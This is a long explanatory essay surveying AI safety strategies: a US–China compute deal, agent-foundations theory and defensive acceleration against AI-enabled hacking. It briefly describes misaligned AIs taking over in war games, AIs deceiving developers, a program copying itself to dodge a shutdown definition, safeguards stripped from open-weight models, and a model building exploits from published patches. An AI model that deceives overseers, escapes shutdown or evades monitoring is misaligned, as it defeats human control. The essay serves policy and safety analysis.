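Adding chips for a decade creates an overhang. If the deal collapsed, both countries would resume the race with far more computing power than they had in 2029.

The plan would let each country destroy the other's new data centres. One way is to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival government. Another is to put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking its opponent's home territory, though the owners would probably wreck their own chips before that happened.

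In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates what happens if nobody carries out the threat. Chips increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes recursive self-improvement about five times as fast:

By 2033: 5² = 25 times as fast

By 2040: 5⁴ = 625 times as fast

A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

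Davidson doubts that either country would punish the other for cheating. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks would, under Plan A, stop them from punishing a cheat, because the punisher would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy and would otherwise soon rebuild everything.

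Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat has to do serious harm, so that governments do it only to stop something they fear even more. He accepts that they might let the cheating go ahead if the danger looked moderate. Even then, the world would have had several extra years of open safety research.

Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would be unlikely to agree to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, though he points out that a safe training method might need ten times as much computing, which is feasible only if chips are plentiful. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, an employee of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that tight limits on chips could by themselves gain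 15 to 30 years.

### What has to hold

Plan A's favoured future has five conditions:

1. Researchers can solve alignment in about a decade, but not in a year or two.

2. Both governments see the danger by 2029.

3. Each can detect cheating by the other.

4. The deal survives changes of leadership.

5. Researchers and regulators use the time well.

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment even in ten years. A billion human-level AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people might do it in a few years if they were honest. So the first condition is circular in the same way as other plans to automate safety research. To get around this, Plan A relies at first on guarded data centres and on AIs from different companies that watch one another. These precautions might contain an AI as capable as a human expert, but not a superintelligence.

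Detecting cheating looks more achievable. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that a Chinese project that begins hiding chips a year before the deal could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project of about this size would need more than ten years to reach a decisive breakthrough.

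The paper's own rule about chips and speed suggests that this could be optimistic. If a company with a fifth of the world's chips would need one year, a project with 1.4%, about 14 times fewer, would need about six years, or less if it copied published algorithms. That would still keep the open projects ahead for a while. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a tiny hidden project could succeed quickly should be even more alarmed by today's giant data centres.

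Chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both sides wanted one. If the Chinese government doesn't know where the chips smuggled into China are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them.

### How long a deal could last

The AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to a halt mainly because it expects any agreement to collapse eventually, and it wants the world to make careful progress before that happens. If an agreement could last for generations, it would be safer to stop until people understand alignment much better.

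Astral Codex Ten supports the pessimistic view with the history of arms control. The last of the START treaties lapsed in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Waiting also has other drawbacks. Hidden projects continue, chips and algorithms keep improving, and the world still faces the threat of nuclear war and pandemics without the help of advanced AI.

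A simple model shows how much depends on the deal lasting. It assumes the chance of collapse is the same every year.

| Chance of collapse each year | Chance the deal lasts 11 years, from 2029 to 2040 | Chance it lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 3% | 72% | 40% |
| 10% | 31% | 4% |

If the annual risk of collapse is 1%, a thirty-year halt is a fairly good bet. If it is 10%, even Plan A will probably collapse before 2040. The argument for a slowdown over a halt is therefore strongest between those rates, where an agreement would probably last eleven years but not thirty. A record like that of START, which collapsed after about thirty years, implies a risk in that range, but a record like the Iran deal's does not.

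The yearly risk may differ between the two kinds of deal. Under a slowdown, AI becomes more valuable and more companies catch up, so more of them could profit by cheating. Under a halt, people give up the benefits of further AI progress and may lose patience.

Plan A also allows the pause in the mid-2030s to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But if Plan A is right that a halt would not last, a long pause might not last either. Kokotajlo says he might advocate something like a halt if there were strong evidence that agreements can last for decades.

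### What the critics doubt

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. He rejects the idea that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who collected many of the reactions, groups Lee with critics who think superintelligence is not coming soon, and agrees that anyone who thinks so should oppose Plan A.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which side is right. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on signs that would make a slowdown worth considering, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz doubts that governments would honour such an if-then commitment, because people have ignored many earlier warning signs.

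A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how Plan A would change if AI progressed more slowly than expected. Davidson points out that self-improvement might stall because companies don't have enough chips. Plan A would then build the missing chips, and if the deal collapsed, that could set off the intelligence explosion the deal was meant to prevent.

Nate Soares expects alignment work done with AI's help to go wrong even with more time. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the scenario's authors partly agrees, conceding that it may be very difficult to make AIs good enough at philosophy to be trusted with the future. The plan's answer is largely that many people would have years to work with human-level AIs. That is a reason for hope, but it doesn't give those people a way to recognise a wrong answer.

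Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, at first thought the scenario needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem is, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. That is a good defence of choosing Plan A over worse plans, but it still depends on the deal, and the plan's authors think there is at least an 80% chance that nothing like the deal will happen.

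Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave feedback on drafts, calls the approach "selective optimism". He says readers cannot easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Kokotajlo regrets that this was not clearer and says everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them. He also partly accepts Ngo's criticism that the story treats AI policy too much as a race with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.

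Another objection is that inspectors can verify where chips are, but not whether officials will act wisely on what they learn. Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, most likely in the early years of the deal. Public research would help, since a company's rivals would have a reason to point out flaws in its safety case, but a government that wants to go ahead can ignore them.

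*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for including almost nothing on how the two countries would make decisions. Kokotajlo expects them to argue case by case and pressure each other with tariffs and other ordinary diplomatic tools. This approach may well be realistic, but it leaves the most important judgements to whoever is in office.

### Whether part of the plan would help

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, says the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". He thinks verification and very strong transparency are enough to achieve a good deal, and that a poor agreement can grow into a better one.

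The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and those went better on average. But in a recent one, the players restricted computing without opening up research. Few people could work with the models, so alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games that went this way.

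War games reflect what the players and organisers already believe, so this is weak evidence. It is also consistent with Greenblatt's claim, because those deals lacked the transparency he considers essential. But Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen, so Greenblatt's claim may not cover the partial deal that governments are most likely to reach.

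A deal that allows more chips but has no credible threat to destroy them could even be worse than no deal. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds, 10% if nobody ever makes one, and 40% if it collapses and leaves a huge stock of chips. If *q* is the chance that it holds, the deal reduces risk only when:

5*q* + 40(1 − *q*) < 10, so *q* must be above about 86%

If the risk is 60% without a deal and 70% after one collapses, the deal has to hold only about 15% of the time to be worth making. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect disaster by default are more willing to accept a flawed deal.

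American regulation alone is a more promising partial version. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. It would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers copy a lot from American ones. A later government could repeal the rule and return the data centres to research, but the United States would have gained some time without waiting for China.

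### What Trump and Xi have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

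US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both countries keep to it, it would not slow the development of more capable AI.

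None of the reported agreements would require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors, publish research or limit training. The dialogue could still be useful, because Kokotajlo imagines the deal less as a single treaty than as constant contact between hundreds of officials, like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Total research transparency would be nice* likewise describes the plan as starting with a crude stopgap and growing into a full system.

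Neither government has shown that it wants that much. In July, Kokotajlo thought China's leaders probably did not take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. The Chinese statement about human control is slight evidence that this is changing, though it commits China to nothing. The United States may be even harder to persuade, because it is ahead. Under Plan A, the US share of the world's AI computing would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Some critics think China would still refuse any deal that left the United States in front.

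The plan's schedule has also become less realistic since July. In *Additional research for Plan A*, one author says the deal looks very good if it starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, but secret projects become much more worrying if it starts then or later. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a deal signed in 2029 would come too late. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo says governments could manage without it at greater cost, but they would still have to start counting chips within months.

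## Building a mathematical theory of agents before building the agents

A halt or a slowdown would only give researchers more time. Some would use it to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. They want results that hold for any kind of AI, including kinds nobody has built yet.

### Why testing would not be enough

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's programme. In one of its examples, a genetic algorithm set to design an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant.

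Tests cover situations people have thought of, but a system smarter than its testers may find plans they could not imagine. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of why such a system should behave well outside the tests. The account has to state exactly what problem the system is solving and why this particular system will solve it. Theorists can start on the first part now, but they need a design before they can work on the second.

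Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but people needed the idea to say what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein think no one has yet described an equivalent ideal solution for general intelligence.

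They also chose problems that people could not safely hand over to AI. A capable AI could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but asking it to design safeguards against deception is circular, because people would have to trust that it wasn't deceiving them. Other plans to automate alignment research have the same problem.

### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what the theory lacks by contrasting two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He affects the game only through the controller and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter her own thinking, and that thinking can go wrong.

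Theorists understand agents like Alexei, who stand outside their environment, quite well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a formula for an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simple ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Any real AI, like Emmy, is part of the environment it has to reason about.

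Emmy's position raises four groups of problems: how to choose an action, how to model a world larger than oneself, how to trust a smarter successor, and how to stop one's own parts from pursuing their own goals. Choosing is hard even when the right answer is obvious. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible might have to choose between $5 and $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. It would therefore take the $5 if it proved the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

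1. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5.

2. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because logicians count an "if" with a false condition as true, and the agent does not take the $10.

3. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove that this is so.

4. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement.

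Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, so more thought does not help. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has since tried to prove the usual criticisms of AIXI as theorems, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

### A market in unproved statements

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls another result the "crown jewel" of its field. That result concerns uncertainty about calculations that nobody has finished.

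Ordinary probability theory works well for an unseen coin toss, but not for an unknown digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, because any statement implies a true one. Under the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as likely as whatever implies it. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, while a sensible person who has not computed the digit would say 10%.

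*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the reasoner sets a price ℙₙ(φ) for the share in a sentence φ and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover publishes new proofs each day.

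A trader is a rule that decides what to buy and sell on each day, given the prices. One can value a trader's cash and shares in every world that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if those values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

No trader whose rule a computer can work out in polynomial time exploits the market.

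Polynomial time means that the computation needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

This rule has many consequences. One concerns claims that can't both be true, such as that a program outputs 0 when given the number 7 and that it outputs 1. If a share in each claim costs 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. If the reasoner makes the same mistake for 8, 9 and every later number, the trader's total profit can grow without limit. So a logical inductor has to learn that the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, and it learns this before anyone has run the program.

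A similar argument applies to the digits of π. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader who sells 1,000 such shares collects $300 and pays out about $100. The trader can keep the risk small by making a few bets at a time and waiting for the theorem prover to settle them. So the price must approach 10 cents if no fast method can predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. Roughly, the algorithm simulates more and more traders, gives each a budget, pools their trades, and looks for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that such prices exist. A logical inductor's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns what it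 currently believes while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. An AI that rewrites itself would need some reason like this to trust its later version.

The result is still a long way from a trained neural network. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm wastes computing power, makes no decisions, and has guarantees only for the very long run. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could be wrong about everything for the first million days. No finite set of observations could therefore show whether a system meets the criterion.

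A language model does not set prices for mathematical sentences, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces an approximation to a logical inductor. Even if training did produce one, developers would learn something about the model's beliefs but not about its goals. Logical induction may do for reasoning what Shannon's tree did for chess, but it doesn't provide a test that developers can run.

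### Wentworth's route to neural networks

MIRI listed properties that an ideal agent should have and looked for mathematics to match, while John Wentworth studied the agents that evolution, markets and training produce. He updates his plan almost every year. *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?* describes an early version, which was to clear up the confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values. By *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he wanted a theory good enough to make interpretability reliable, so that researchers could find a suitable target among the AI's own concepts and redirect its search process towards that target.

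This works only if an AI's concepts resemble ours. Wentworth expects many of them to, because the world itself determines which summaries are useful. In a box of gas, collisions quickly wipe out any usable information about individual molecules. After that, a human and a superintelligence would both base their best predictions on the energy, the number of molecules and the volume alone.

He reported in *The Plan − 2024 Update* that a tool called natural latents had basically solved the biggest problem with his mathematics, how to handle approximation, and that it was time to put the theory into practice, ultimately by building a product that people would use. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update* he was looking for the next way to make progress and did not yet know what it would look like. A commenter on that post objected that concepts such as love and humour probably depend on having a human-like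 mind. This is a serious problem for the plan, because the gas example is evidence only about physical concepts, and alignment needs the human ones.

Wentworth defends putting theory first by pointing out that engineering tends to work where people already have a solid theory, and that without one there are too many designs to try. Today's AI is a counterexample, since companies built it without a good theory of why it works. But they could measure whether a model had become more capable, and they have no equally good measure of whether it is aligned.

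### A field without experiments

Most people in agent foundations run no experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that creating one to study would be too dangerous. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

One critic replies that this comparison assumes what it should prove. Computation turned out to have a neat mathematical definition, but nobody has found one for many other intuitive ideas. Theorists can also already study two kinds of agent, humans and current AI models. The critic asks why anyone would expect a theory that applies to neither to apply to the first dangerous system.

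For agent foundations to prevent a catastrophe, the theory has to fit the AI that developers actually build, or developers have to replace today's AI with something it does fit. Whether either will happen matters more than the general dispute about armchair science, in which each side can list famous successes. Soon after the 2014 agenda appeared, a reader wrote in *MIRI's technical research agenda* that safety theory would have to develop alongside capable AI, not ahead of it. That prediction has mostly held up, because capable AI arrived without the theory.

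The strategy also depends on the theory being necessary. Developers can do without the theory if trial and correction keeps working on systems smarter than their testers. The incidents of 2026 and the evidence of reward-seeking make it plausible that trial and correction would fail on such systems, but they do not show that a mathematical theory would succeed.

Developers would also have to use the theory, perhaps by giving up a profitable design that it could not show to be safe. Resolution, a new nonprofit, says that none of the existing groups working on alignment theory has yet affected how frontier models work. A company in a close race is unlikely to switch to a slower method unless a law requires it.

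Finally, there has to be enough time to develop the theory. Soares and Fallenstein were answering readers who thought smarter-than-human AI was decades away. If it is on course to arrive in 2027, only a halt to AI development could provide enough time.

### Why MIRI changed its plan

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. *New paper* (2016) announced that MIRI would spend about half its research time on a second agenda, aimed at machine learning. From 2017, MIRI worked mainly on a programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares said in 2020 that this programme had "largely failed".

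In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says it now hoped for an international agreement to stop frontier development long enough to "find some realistic path forward".

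MIRI said that technical work was unlikely to produce results in time unless policy gained more years for it, so it decided to work on policy. It did not say that the mathematics was wrong. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought people at today's level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI did best.

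The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had not yet found funding.

### Who carries on

Demski and Garrabrant now work at Resolution with Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the nonprofit's launch in June under its original name, Sequent. Resolution has a $160 million grant, but $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

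Resolution is betting on several kinds of theory and experiment at once, and on AI to speed them up. Some of its researchers hope to prove that a training method would produce safe behaviour under certain assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Resolution doesn't expect to prove that a neural network is safe. The bet would still have some value if the researchers found only obstacles, because they plan to publicise them widely, which would help people campaigning for a halt.

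The agent foundations team has more modest expectations: Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Gillen ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical research. The team continues because somebody will need the knowledge if there is time, and because its members find the questions interesting. Those are reasonable motives for a few researchers who would do this work better than any other, but they are weak reasons for most of the field to join them.

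### Betting on a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, is preparing for AI that works more like a brain. He thinks most of the human brain learns nearly everything from scratch, while a smaller and older part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger and sociability. Those drives act somewhat like the reward in reinforcement learning. If engineers copied the learning part, they would have to write the drives themselves, and a careless choice could produce a very capable AI with no concern for people. Byrnes therefore studies how the brain's circuits produce compassion and other social feelings.

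His work directly answers the objection about love and humour, because an AI with a similar architecture might form similar concepts. But it would help mainly if today's language models stall, or if something brain-like overtakes them before they become dangerous. The progress of 2026 makes a stall less likely, but human or automated AI researchers might still discover a brain-like design. Inspectors who count chips might miss such a design if it needed much less computing power.

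David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. The approach does not depend on how the AI works inside, so a company could use an untrusted neural network to produce a plan and its proof, and carry out the plan only if the proof passed.

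This approach is attractive where people understand the system well. Engineers can write down the physics of a power grid and the voltages it must stay within. It's much harder to specify what counts as harmful advice, or to model how millions of readers would respond to it. The proof also doesn't cover events that the model leaves out. The approach could work with today's AI and without a theory of agents, but it protects only the uses that go through the verifier. A developer who skips the check for general-purpose agents therefore gains little.

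### What automated mathematics changes

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best news yet for these strategies. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 autonomous agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Until very recently, writing such proofs was extremely laborious.

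Writing proofs is also unusually safe to delegate to AI, because even an AI trying to mislead its developers can't get a faulty proof past a sound checker. Guaranteed safe AI benefits most directly from this delegation, because the effort of producing proofs was one of its main obstacles.

The checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Suppose researchers define a program as safe to shut down if it always stops when its operator sends a signal. An AI could correctly prove that a program meets this definition even if the program starts a copy of itself on another computer before stopping. The definition would then be useless because the copy would keep running.

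*Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* describes two projects, one that took 10 days and cost about $6,300 in AI use and another that took 35 days and cost about $15,000. In both, people still chose the theorem, settled the definitions and audited the final statement. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding and that theorems and proofs were only ever a by-product.

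Agent foundations has an especially large share of this kind of work. In a forum discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter calls many of the field's problems ill-defined or intractable. The $5 and $10 problem, for instance, seems to need a theory of what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Theorists have no impossible situations to examine, so they must first argue about what properties such situations ought to have. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, says in the same discussion that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem.

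In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist reports that models were good at finding known results but "almost always useless" for anything novel. This assessment covers models older than Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the theorist was still testing, and is probably out of date.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the definitions. Suppose that the theory would take people 30 years, that choosing definitions is a share *d* of the work, and that AI makes everything else 100 times as fast:

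Time needed = 30 × (*d* + (1 − *d*) ÷ 100) years

If definitions make up 50% of the work (*d* = 50%), the theory still takes about 15 years, and if they make up 10%, it takes a little over 3. To finish in two years, *d* would have to be less than 6%.

Faster theorem proving should also speed up the choice of definitions. Before 2016, theorists had a long list of properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues found one criterion that implied many of them. An AI could test thousands of candidate criteria against such a list and discard any that led to absurd results. People would still have to decide what belonged on the list, and a missing item could matter as much as the copied program in the shutdown example. Resolution, which has bet more on automation than anyone else in the field, is not confident that automation will work in time, even if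 the AIs are honest.

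## Speeding up defences so society can withstand dangerous AI

People who doubt that anyone will have a theory of safe AI in time can still try to limit the damage an unsafe AI could do. One way to do this is defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect against attack so that society can withstand dangerous AI even if it is widely available. Its supporters would rather fix a million vulnerable computers than rely on every AI developer to be careful.

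### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to an older proposal to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

For Buterin, a technology is defensive if it makes protecting people easier relative to attacking them. His examples fall into four fields.

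| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Supplies and communications that survive the loss of long supply chains, such as satellite internet in Ukraine |
| Biological | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater testing, masks, vaccines that many countries can make |
| Computer security | Secure chips, software that isolates each program from the rest, mathematical proofs that code is correct |
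| Information | Prediction markets, and notes on misleading posts that appear only if people with opposing politics approve them |

People can agree on who the attacker is more easily in computer security than in information defence. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's bank account is a thief, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation. Some technologies, such as AI that finds flaws in software, help both attackers and defenders, which makes them hard to classify.

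Buterin prefers defence to central control because he sees too many plans that give a small group extreme power and hope it will be wise. In his nine small online polls, most people preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting any single group monopolise it. The group in control may also be the main danger. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that armed forces are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence, and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules. He also thinks strong defences make free societies easier to maintain. Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, a government has less reason to spy on everyone if hackers can't do much harm.

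The objection he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said his programme would be fine if powerful AI were fifty years away, but it might be only three. He replied in 2025 that he would also support some ways of slowing dangerous AI. One is to make people legally liable for damage, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give every bank and laboratory a reason to secure its systems. If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would support building industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve them every week. Those bodies could then cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

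Buterin calls both measures temporary, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. So defences would have to be ready by the end of any pause.

### The same measures without superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend many of the same measures for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society slowly, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Their strategy is resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs.

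Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because a request often doesn't show how the output will be used. A persuasive email, for example, could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers. If everyone relies on the same few models, a single flaw can expose everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

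Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced in open-ended research.

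Buterin and Narayanan disagree most about misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from it speculative because a system that badly misinterprets its instructions should fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. The break-ins of 2026 did little lasting damage, but they weaken this argument because pre-release tests had missed the behaviour.

### What has to be true

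Defensive acceleration helps most in a future where defence can be made to take fewer resources than attack, dangerous abilities spread slowly enough for people to prepare, no single system becomes strong enough to overwhelm every defence, and someone pays for protection even when most of the benefit goes to others.

### Computer security

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. This is defensive acceleration in practice, but a single company chose who would get protection first, and Buterin dislikes that kind of central control.

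*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), an Epoch AI review of the public evidence, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This is a problem for Glasswing, because defenders mainly need help finding flaws.

The head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model. They can't easily use a closed model whose developer blocks hacking, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those closed models date from March or April, about when Glasswing began. GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the trend.

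The gap is smaller on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap is closing. But defenders who plan on having six months may have only three.

How much a head start helps depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose that defenders need two months to find a flaw and write a fix, and that half of the systems still exposed install it in every period of *h* months. If the head start is *L* months, the share protected when the ability becomes public is:

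1 − 0.5^((*L* − 2) ÷ *h*)

| Half of the exposed systems install the fix every | Protected after a 6.5-month head start | Protected after a 3-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 96% | 50% |
| 3 months | 65% | 21% |
| 12 months | 23% | 6% |

The two-month delay and the installation rates are invented, but they show that a long head start can't easily make up for slow installation. In the slowest case, defenders would need a head start of more than four and a half years to protect 96% of systems. Even that may not be enough, because attackers need only one way in. If a company's software has ten such flaws, and the company has an independent 96% chance of having fixed each one, the chance that it has fixed all ten is only about two in three.

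Fixes can also help attackers. In a controlled test for Epoch AI, Lee (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For flaws like these, the important delay is between publishing a fix and installing it. Browsers usually update themselves quickly, but a factory or hospital may run old software for years.

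In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin predicts that in the long run, developers will use AI to find the flaws in critical software before they release it, leaving attackers with little to find. Anthropic's repairs to its own systems show that a company with the best models can already fix flaws on a large scale. But Buterin accepts that in the short term, an attacker whose AI is much better than everyone else's at finding flaws would find plenty to exploit.

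That short term may have begun. In October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws so quickly that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He takes the strain on the people who respond to attacks as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet. He still expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

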